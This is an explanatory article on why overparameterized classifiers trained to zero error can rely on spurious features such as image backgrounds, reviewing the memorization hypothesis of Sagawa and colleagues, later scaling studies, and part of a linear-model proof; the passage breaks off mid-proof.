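# The bias of overparameterized models toward memorizing fewer examples, and how it decides which features they use

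## Background: many solutions fit the data, and training picks one

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Training adjusts the function's numerical parameters until it gives the right labels on a set of examples. A small model usually cannot label every training example correctly. An *overparameterized* model is large enough to do so, and many different settings of its parameters will work. Each such setting is called a *zero-training-error solution*, or interpolating solution. These solutions all give the same labels to the training examples, but they may label other inputs differently.

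Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, proposed that among the solutions that fit the training data, training favors those that memorize fewer examples. If they are right, training can favor a misleading feature over a more reliable but noisier one, because the misleading feature explains nearly all of the training set and so leaves fewer examples to memorize. They offered this as an explanation for the experimental finding that enlarging a model can raise its error on rare kinds of input while lowering its average error.

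### Cows, camels and ten exceptions

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the standard example of telling cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. As an invented case, suppose the training set has 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. Suppose also that in a fifth of the photographs in each group, the animal is so distant or badly lit that its outline suggests the wrong species.

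A model that classifies by the background gets 90 of the 100 photographs right. If it has enough parameters, it can fit the other 10 using details found nowhere else in the training set, such as a particular fence post or a pattern of noise in the pixels. A model that classifies by the animal gets 80 right and can fit the 20 unclear photographs in the same way. Both models then have zero training error. New photographs don't contain these details, so accuracy on them depends only on whether the model uses the background or the animal.

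| | Background model | Animal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training photographs the rule gets right | 90 | 80 |
| Training photographs to memorize | 10 | 20 |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error, cows on grass and camels on sand | 0% | 20% |
| Test error, cows on sand and camels on grass | 100% | 20% |
| Average test error, same mix as in training | 10% | 20% |

The background model wins on average and is worse than useless for a cow on a beach.

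In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of this task to isolate the effect of the peculiar details. Each input contained an animal feature and a background feature, and the background matched the label in 90% of training examples. They made the background feature larger in scale so that the model would learn it faster. In one condition, they also added random numbers unique to each example. In both conditions, the model first learned the background, which could not fit the exceptions. Without the random numbers, it then moved its decision boundary to use the animal feature. With them, it fit the exceptions through the random numbers and kept relying on the background. Since the animal feature was reliable, the model's initial preference for the background came from scale. The simulation therefore supports the claim that memorization removes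 the pressure to learn the animal, but leaves open whether the number of exceptions determines which feature the model uses.

### Features, groups and errors

The animal is a *core feature*, a part of the input whose relation to the label holds in every group of examples and at test time. (Nagarajan and colleagues call such features "invariant".) The background is a *spurious feature*, which goes with the label in most but not all training examples, and not reliably at test time. Someone has to decide which features are core and which are spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers who treat image backgrounds as irrelevant are making a judgment about the task, and a biologist might well want a model to learn that camels live in deserts.

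The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each equal $1$ or $-1$, with cow and grass as $1$ and camel and sand as $-1$. Each example belongs to one of four groups $g = (y, a)$. The spurious attribute agrees with the label ($a = y$) in the two *majority groups* and disagrees with it ($a = -y$) in the two *minority groups*. The *majority fraction* $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of training examples in the majority groups, which is 0.9 in the example above.

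Average error hides what happens in the minority groups, so Sagawa and colleagues evaluate a model $w$ by its *worst-group error*, the error rate in the group where it does worst:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w; (x, y))\right]$$

Here $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In the example, the worst-group error is 100% for the background model and 20% for the animal model.

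The usual way to train a model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average training loss with no regard to groups:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{ERM}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\ell(w; (x, y))\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ is a smooth measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the hat on $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over the training set. *Reweighting* divides each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, the fraction of training examples in its group, so that every group counts equally:

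$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{reweight}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{1}{\hat{p}_g}\,\ell(w; (x, y))\right]$$

A cow on sand gets the weight 1/0.05 = 20, and a cow on grass gets 1/0.45, about 2.2. These weights change which mistakes add least to the loss when a model is too small to fit every example. They change much less for a model that fits every example, because a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 20.

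### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto landscapes from the Places dataset. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (all other species). The spurious attribute is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so that it has enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The average test accuracy then weights each combination of bird and background by its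 share of the training set.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. Here the label is hair color, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender, which gives four groups. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Nobody constructed the correlation between hair color and gender, which makes CelebA the more realistic test. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to gender, such as how many wrong labels they contain.

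In a 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each dataset with ERM. Training accuracy reached at least 99.9% even in the worst group. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. For Waterbirds, the conference slides of Sagawa, Koh and colleagues give the test error for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The network had fit essentially all 56 training examples in that last group.

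### Inductive bias, norms and margins

*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a model and its training procedure to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It depends on the architecture, the scale of the inputs, the initial parameter values, any penalty on large weights, and the algorithm that updates the weights. There is no complete account of how these factors combine in deep networks, but linear classifiers are simple enough for an exact result.

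A linear classifier has one weight per input feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products to get a score $w \cdot x$, and predicts $1$ or $-1$ according to the score's sign. The *norm* of the weights is their length as a vector, $\|w\| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots}$. The *margin* of a training example with label $y$ is its signed distance from the decision boundary, $y\,(w \cdot x)/\|w\|$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The margin of the whole classifier is the smallest margin among its training examples. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes neither the predictions nor the margins, so both depend only on the direction of $w$.

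When the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions can label the training data correctly, and, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, some of them generalize well and others do not. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent selects. Gradient descent is the basic training algorithm: it repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Their theorem covers data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly and the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ with $u = y\,(w \cdot x)$. The weights after $t$ steps have the form

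$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ such that }\; y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so much more slowly than $\log t$ that it stops mattering for the direction. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the *minimum-norm separator*. It points in the same direction as the *max-margin classifier*, the one that keeps its nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. The two descriptions match because a classifier whose lowest value of $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is exactly 1 has a margin of $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest norm gives the widest margin.

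This happens because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Even when every prediction is right, scaling up the weights still lowers the loss, so their norm grows without limit. Each example's contribution to the update shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary have much influence, and they turn $w$ toward the direction that puts the boundary as far from them as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with linear regression, where training selects the minimum-norm solution from the many that fit the data.

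Soudry and colleagues give two qualifications that matter in practice. First, convergence is very slow. The distance to the max-margin direction typically falls as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$, so a training run can stop with a tiny loss and still be far from the limit. Second, the result is specific to gradient descent, and Adam, a popular alternative that adapts its step sizes, has a different bias. Sagawa and colleagues observe that reweighting does not change the limit. Multiplying some losses by 20 changes the path training takes but not the direction it converges to.

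A preference for small norms already gives some reason to expect less memorizing. If a feature equals 1 on every cow and −1 on every camel, a single weight of 1 on that feature gives every photograph the required score. Fitting one odd photograph by details found only in it takes additional weight that doesn't help fit any other photograph.

### Three meanings of "memorization"

Generally, a model memorizes an example when it fits it using details specific to that example, so the fit does not carry over to others. Researchers have tested for memorization in three ways, which sometimes give different results for the same example.

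In its informal sense, "memorizing" applies to groups of examples. Sagawa and colleagues say a network memorizes the minority when it has zero training error but high test error on that group. They infer this from the two error rates, so we can't tell which details the network used, or which of the 56 waterbirds on land it would have recognized without memorizing them.

The same paper defines memorization exactly for a linear model in which each input includes a long block of random noise features. With enough of these features, the noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other, so weight placed along it changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other. An example counts as memorized when the weight along its own noise exceeds a threshold. This definition requires knowing which features are noise, which we don't know for photographs.

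The *memorization score* works for any training algorithm. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, a training set $S$ and an example $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S)}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right],$$

where $h$ is the trained model, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$, and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If training runs that include a certain cow on sand always classify it correctly, and runs without it do so one time in ten, its score is 0.9.

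Computing this directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead train a few thousand models on random subsets containing 70% of the data, then compare the models trained on an example with those that were not. Later work reduces the computation further. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) computes scores only for the hardest 5% of training samples. Bayat and colleagues replace the rate of correct answers with the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and approximate the resulting score.

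An example's score depends on what else is in the training set. Two nearly identical photographs of the same cow on sand could both score close to zero, because training on either one teaches the model to classify the other, even if the model relies on a fence post in both pictures. A high score doesn't always mean that fitting the example is useless. Feldman and Zhang found that high-scoring examples included mislabeled images and outliers, but also merely unusual images that helped the model classify similar test images.

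### The hypothesis

Sagawa and colleagues arrived at their hypothesis by comparing a model that estimates the spurious attribute and memorizes the minority with a model that estimates the label from the core feature and memorizes whatever noise makes it get wrong. In their simulated data the two attributes were equally easy to learn, which left the number of memorized examples as the main difference. The hypothesis, stated in full, is this: *among the zero-training-error solutions open to an overparameterized model, the inductive bias of the model class and training algorithm favors those that memorize as few training examples as possible.*

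When the spurious feature has almost no noise, we can roughly predict which feature the model will use by comparing how much of the training set it would have to memorize with each. With the spurious feature, it must memorize a share $1 - p_{\text{maj}}$. With the core feature, it must memorize the share $q$ that the core feature gets wrong. The model should therefore use the spurious feature when $1 - p_{\text{maj}} < q$. In the cows and camels example, these shares are 0.1 and 0.2, so the model uses the background. With 30 exceptions instead of 10, they would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the model should use the animal. Real solutions can mix the two features, and the proof for the linear model uses norms rather than counts of memorized examples.

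The hypothesis concerns which solution training picks when many fit the data perfectly. Whether models can memorize is a separate and settled question, since standard networks reach high training accuracy even on randomly labeled data. Under the hypothesis, a large model will still memorize a lot if every available solution requires it. The hypothesis doesn't apply to models too small to fit the exceptions, because they have no perfect fits to choose from.

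This explanation is weakest when $q$ is zero. If the core feature always matches the label, using it requires no memorizing, so a network that only minimized the number of exceptions should always choose it. Nagarajan and colleagues object that in many image tasks the object's shape determines the label, yet trained networks still rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues concede that their simulations assume a noisier core feature, and that training might not pick an accurate classifier based on core features for another reason, such as its needing larger weights.

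## Experiments that vary model size and data

In their 2019 paper on Waterbirds and CelebA, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that networks did worse on rare groups when the penalty on large weights was weaker. Weakening the penalty lets a network fit its training data more closely, as does making the network larger. The following year, Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of size directly. They kept the data and training objective fixed, enlarged the model past the point of zero training error, and measured average and worst-group test error at each size.

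### Larger models under reweighting

The main experiments used reweighting, so each group counted equally in the training loss. On CelebA, this gives each of the 1,387 blond men a weight of about 117. Misclassifying blond men therefore greatly increases the training loss of a model too small to fit every example.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. The width sets the number of channels in each layer. The narrowest network could not fit the data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% at test time. As the width grew, training error went to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. The error on small groups fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next, so the reported figures are averages over the last ten passes.

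The Waterbirds model was simpler. The researchers passed each image through a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They left this network's weights alone and took the output $x$ of its last layer. From $x$ they computed $m$ *random features*,

$$\text{ReLU}(Wx) \in \mathbb{R}^m,$$

where each row of $W$ is a random direction and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They then fit a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, to these features. Training adjusts only the $m$ weights of the classifier, so $m$ measures the model's size. They varied it from 1 to 10,000.

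The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 random features, which still had a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. Average test error, by contrast, fell on both datasets as the models grew.

The large models had their highest test errors on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fit every training example in those groups. The small models learned patterns that worked reasonably well in all four groups. A large model could have used the same patterns and memorized the examples that didn't fit them, which on CelebA would have been at most 12.4% of any group. Training produced a different solution, so Sagawa and colleagues looked to inductive bias for an explanation.

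The image evidence comes from one deep network that learns its own features, trained on CelebA, and one linear classifier trained on fixed features from another dataset. The groups in both datasets also differ in uncontrolled ways, so the researchers built an artificial dataset in which they could set each feature's properties.

### A synthetic dataset with adjustable noise

Each synthetic example has 100 core features and 100 spurious features. With $d = 100$ and $\mathbf{1}$ standing for a list of 100 ones, Sagawa and colleagues drew them as

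$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 I_d), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 I_d).$$

Every core feature is thus the label $y$ plus its own random noise, and every spurious feature is the spurious attribute $a$ plus noise. The *spurious-core information ratio* compares the two noise levels:

$$r_{\text{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

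The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random features. The default setting had $n = 3000$ training examples and a majority fraction $p_{\text{maj}}$ of 0.9. The noise variance was 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones, a ratio of 100. A high ratio means that the spurious features are less noisy than the core ones.

This design removes two complications that arise with photographs. The groups differ only in their values of $y$ and $a$, so no group has more wrong labels or blurrier images than the others. The label and the spurious attribute also enter the input in the same mathematical form, so recovering one doesn't require a more complicated function than recovering the other.

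The simulation reproduced the pattern from the image datasets. An underparameterized model (one too small to reach zero training error) had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%. The worst-group error of very large models leveled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower than that of the small models. The large models did very well on the majority groups but badly on the minority groups, even though they had fit the minority training examples perfectly.

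To check whether the spurious features were responsible, the researchers replaced them with noise centered on zero, which kept the number of inputs the same but removed any information about $a$. Overparameterization then no longer did harm, and an overparameterized model had the lowest worst-group error. This rules out the explanation that large models simply overfit noisy data and that small groups suffer most from it.

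They then varied the two properties of the data separately. Raising the majority fraction made overparameterization more harmful. With balanced groups ($p_{\text{maj}} = 0.5$), overparameterized models had lower worst-group error than every underparameterized model. Raising the information ratio had a similar effect. The researchers changed this ratio only through the noise in the spurious features, so the best error achievable from the core features stayed the same. Large models had higher worst-group error than small ones only when the ratio was about 1 or more. The worst-group error of small models rose with the majority fraction but hardly changed with the ratio. Average error fell as model size increased in every setting.

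### From the simulations to the hypothesis

The noise levels determine how many examples each kind of rule would leave to memorize. The average of the 100 core features has mean $y$ and variance $100/100 = 1$. Its sign is wrong when the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. In the default setting, the average of the spurious features has a variance of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches $a$. A rule based on the spurious features therefore gets the majority right and the minority wrong.

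| Setting | Mistakes of the spurious rule, out of 3,000 | Mistakes of the core rule, out of 3,000 | Effect of overparameterization on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default ($p_{\text{maj}} = 0.9$, ratio 100) | 300 | about 476 | Harmful |
| Balanced groups ($p_{\text{maj}} = 0.5$, ratio 100) | 1,500 | about 476 | Helpful |
| Equally noisy features ($p_{\text{maj}} = 0.9$, ratio 1) | about 681 | about 476 | Harm begins around this ratio |

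The first two rows fit the hypothesis well. In the default setting, a model that uses the spurious features has fewer points to memorize, and with balanced groups it has about three times as many. The third row fits less well. With a majority fraction of 0.9, the two counts are equal at a ratio of about 2, so by a strict count there should be no harm at a ratio of 1.

The count compares two extreme models, each ignoring one set of features. The trained models were less extreme. A model that used only the spurious features would get nearly every minority test example wrong, but the observed error was about 55%. Random noise in the predictions can't explain the gap, because it would have raised the error in the majority groups too. More likely, the large models gave substantial weight to both sets of features. The two sets agree in the majority groups but nearly cancel out in the minority groups,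 so the models' predictions there are close to chance.

Sagawa and colleagues inferred from the two sweeps that the models are biased toward memorizing as few points as possible. The models relied on the spurious features when the minority group was small and those features had little noise, which is when relying on them leaves few points to memorize.

The inference is indirect, since the researchers changed the data and measured errors but did not measure which examples the models had memorized. The results would look the same if training favored the feature that best predicts the training labels, rather than the one that leaves the fewest examples to memorize. For a rule based on a single feature, the number of examples left to memorize equals the number of training mistakes the rule makes, so both explanations pick the same feature in every row of the table. An experiment to tell them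 apart would have to change how hard exceptions are to memorize without changing how well each feature predicts the labels.

Each sweep also changed more than the number of exceptions. With the total fixed at 3,000 examples, a higher majority fraction means fewer exceptions but also more examples from which the model can learn the spurious relation. Reducing the noise in the spurious features lowers the number of exceptions, but it also makes those features a stronger signal for any learning algorithm.

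*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found a similar dependence on the data in image experiments. ERM models tended to do worse across groups when the misleading feature had a stronger correlation with the label. They relied almost exclusively on that feature when it was simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark. The first result matches the sweep over the majority fraction, although the versions with the stronger correlation also had two underrepresented groups instead of one. The second result matches less closely because simplicity is not the same as low noise, and the synthetic data held simplicity constant on purpose. If simplicity has its own effect, counting exceptions does not fully explain which features a model uses.

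### Larger models without reweighting

A year later, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied the case where the groups are unknown, which rules out reweighting and makes ERM the natural choice. They varied the depth and width of standard networks for images (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and text (BERT). Some models started from random weights, and others from *pre-training*, meaning earlier training on a different and usually larger dataset. They trained every model until its average training accuracy was at or near 100%.

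The four tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA hair color, CelebA lipstick (predicting whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute), and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction"), or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word like "no" or "never", the label is far more likely to be "contradiction" than "entailment". A model can use this as a shortcut, but only on the examples that contain such a word.

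Increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance in any of these series. For models that started from random weights, size made almost no difference. For pre-trained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. To check that the trends did not depend on one split of the data, the researchers reshuffled the training, validation and test sets while keeping the group proportions fixed.

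Pham and colleagues present their findings as complementary to the 2020 results, because they studied ERM and the earlier harm appeared under reweighting. This reading can be checked, because Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiments with ERM on the same data and reported the results in their appendix. The table gives worst-group test errors from both sets of runs.

| Dataset | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, zero training error | ERM, across model sizes |
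| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

In the 2020 experiments, ERM models had high worst-group error at every size, even though their average error improved, reaching 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds with 6,000 random features. Reweighting helped small models a great deal, and only small reweighted models had low worst-group error in the table. This benefit disappeared as the models grew, leaving large reweighted models in roughly the same range as ERM models. This agrees with the linear result that reweighting does not change the limit of gradient descent.

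The two papers also agree where their experiments overlap. Pham and colleagues reran the random-features experiment on Waterbirds with ERM. Worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features, which is no better than guessing. Their summary of ERM results reports worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on the CelebA hair color task. Errors this high are compatible with the claim that "larger models do not hurt", because the smaller models were no better.

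I expect ERM to give a flat line even if the memorization hypothesis is right, but for a different reason at each end.

A small model has to make some training errors, and it makes fewer on average by relying on the spurious feature because the exceptions are rare. A large model can fit every training example, and the hypothesis is that it relies on the spurious feature because that leaves fewer examples to memorize. Both models do badly on the worst group, so comparing model sizes under ERM cannot test the hypothesis.

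The improvement from larger pre-trained models is harder to explain by a bias toward memorizing fewer examples. If pre-training on more varied images helps a larger network recognize bird shapes, a rule based on the bird leaves fewer training examples to memorize. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading in 5% of the training images. By a rough count, relying on the bird would therefore require less memorization than relying on the background once the network misjudged fewer than 5% of the birds. That would fit the hypothesis, but Pham and colleagues did not measure how many birds each network could recognize without the background. Larger pre-trained networks might also do better for reasons unrelated to memorization.

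### Pre-training, class balance and recent models

Later studies do not support a general rule that larger models do better or worse on rare groups. The effect of size depends on what the model learned in pretraining, how the researchers balanced the training data, and which test they used.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that large models can improve both average and worst-group performance if corrected after training. According to their slides, the corrections retrain only the final classification layer or move the threshold at which the model chooses one class over another. If such small changes are enough, a large network can predict poorly on a rare group even when its internal features contain the information needed to classify that group.

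The amount of pre-training data also matters. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) compared models pre-trained on 1.3 million and 12.8 million images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, improved significantly when model size and pre-training data increased together. With the smaller pre-training set, they did much worse than convolutional networks, an older type of image network that includes ResNets.

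LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) ran the later study closest to the 2020 design, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They took pre-trained image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, some large enough to reach zero training error and some not, and trained them to completion on four datasets. They combined this with *class-balancing*, which gives each label equal representation but ignores the spurious attribute. On CelebA, for example, it gives blond and non-blond people equal representation, but not men and women among the blonds.

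With suitable class-balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group. The gains reached 12 percentage points for models that fit their training data perfectly and 40 points for models that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well after the models reached zero training error. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. The drop was largest on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are a spurious sign of toxicity. Even with balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once the models could fit all the training data.

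These results limit what one can conclude from both earlier papers. LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments and found that class-balancing greatly increased the benefit of larger models on Waterbirds. On CelebA it raised accuracy at every size but left the trend unchanged. Accuracy on both datasets also rose as models grew past the point of zero training error, which shows that fitting every example does not automatically cause the harm reported in 2020. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that a favorable spurious-core information ratio might explain why these two datasets behave differently from CivilComments, but they leave the question open.

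They also saw reweighting lose its effect within a single training run. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the rarer class more weight, or sampling it more often, made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on. By the end, the models did no better than models trained without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting the minority group within the rarer class. The pattern resembles the 2020 result, but with longer training instead of a larger model. In both cases, the advantage of reweighting fades as the model comes to fit the examples that reweighting emphasizes.

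In the largest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 public models that match images to text descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and no training on the test tasks. The tests used CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead a model about the type of car. The rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

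Even the figure for CelebA overstates the effect of size, because larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, including their training data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the image network, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was on average 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, however, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The amount of training data predicted accuracy more consistently, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they provide little evidence about memorization, because the models never trained on the CelebA or UrbanCars groups and so had no labeled exceptions from those tasks to fit.

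*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared three Tülu3 language models, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, that share the same supervised fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model how to respond. The researchers looked for accidental links between a feature of the request and the style of the answer. For example, models gave shorter answers to requests in Malay or Indonesian, and they left out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". All three models had learned these links. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. The experiment measured how strongly these features change a model's behavior, and did not test whether the models had memorized the conversations that break the pattern.

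## The proof in a linear model

In a random-features model, every feature mixes signal with noise, so no one can identify which weights are used for memorization. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proved their result in a simpler model where the noise has its own block of inputs, which they call the *explicit-memorization* setting.

### One core feature, one spurious feature, N noise features

Each example has a single core feature, a single spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

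$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

The training set has $n$ examples, $n_{\text{maj}}$ from the majority groups and $n_{\text{min}}$ from the minority groups. The model is a linear classifier with one weight per input, $w = [w_{\text{core}}, w_{\text{spu}}, w_{\text{noise}}]$, and its size is set by $N$, the number of noise weights. When $N = 0$, the model has only two weights and can't fit noisy data perfectly, but when $N$ is much larger than $n$, it can fit any labels.

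The single core feature stands in for the average of the 100 core features in the earlier synthetic data. To check this correspondence, Sagawa and colleagues simulated the linear model with $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0.01$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$, and compared it with the random-features model in its default setting. The worst-group errors agreed once both models were overparameterized. They differed at very small sizes because a few random projections capture the core signal poorly, while the linear model always takes $x_{\text{core}}$ directly as an input.

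The proof defines the trained classifier as the limit of logistic regression with a vanishing penalty on the squared norm. On separable data, this limit is again the max-margin classifier, with or without reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues call $w$ a *separator* if it gives every training example a score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ of at least 1. The max-margin classifier is the separator with the smallest squared norm, $w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \|w_{\text{noise}}\|^2$.

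### Why a noise vector affects only its own example

The squared length of one example's noise vector is a sum of $N$ terms, each with an average of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/N$, so it is close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ when $N$ is large. The dot product of two different noise vectors averages zero and has a typical size of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt{N}$. With $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, squared lengths stay within a few hundredths of 1 and dot products are around 0.01, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

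A minimum-norm separator has no reason to put noise weight in any direction perpendicular to all the training noise vectors, since that would add to the norm without changing any training score. Its noise weights are therefore a combination of those vectors:

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}.$$

The noise part of the score for example $j$ is then

$$w_{\text{noise}} \cdot x_{\text{noise}}^{(j)} = \alpha^{(j)} \|x_{\text{noise}}^{(j)}\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \alpha^{(i)}\, x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)} \cdot x_{\text{noise}}^{(j)} \approx \alpha^{(j)} \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2.$$

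Raising $\alpha^{(j)}$ corrects the model's prediction on example $j$ and barely changes its predictions on the other training examples. It doesn't help on a test example either, because the test example's noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in the training set.

Many small dot products can still add up. With $n = 1{,}000$ training examples and $N = 10{,}000$, a thousand terms of size 0.01 with random signs sum to about 0.3, which is large compared with the required score of 1. So the approximation is good only when $N$ is much larger than $n$. The proof makes the stronger assumption that every dot product is below $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/n^6$. Since the typical size is $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt{N}$, this requires an $N$ above roughly $n^{12}$, which no real model could reach. This assumption keeps the algebra short and isn't an estimate of the model size at which harm begins.

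### γ-memorization

Sagawa and colleagues say that a model *γ-memorizes* example $i$ if

$$|\alpha^{(i)}| \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for a chosen constant $\gamma$. Multiplying both sides by $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ makes the definition easier to read: the example's own noise moves its score by at least $\gamma^2$. The main proof uses $\gamma^2 = 0.9$. An example with the required score of exactly 1 then counts as memorized if its noise supplies at least 0.9 of that score and the two real features supply 0.1 or less.

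Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, their contributions to the squared norm simply add:

$$\|w_{\text{noise}}\|^2 \approx \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \sum_i \left(\alpha^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

Each memorized example therefore adds at least $\gamma^4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, or $0.81/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ at the threshold of 0.9, so a separator with a small norm can't have memorized many examples. The proof doesn't need the converse, which is false because a separator might memorize only a few examples but need a very large $\alpha^{(i)}$ for each.

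### What each feature costs on its own

Suppose first that the classifier ignores the core feature. Proposition 1 states that, when the spurious feature has very little noise and $N$ is large enough, some separator of this kind satisfies

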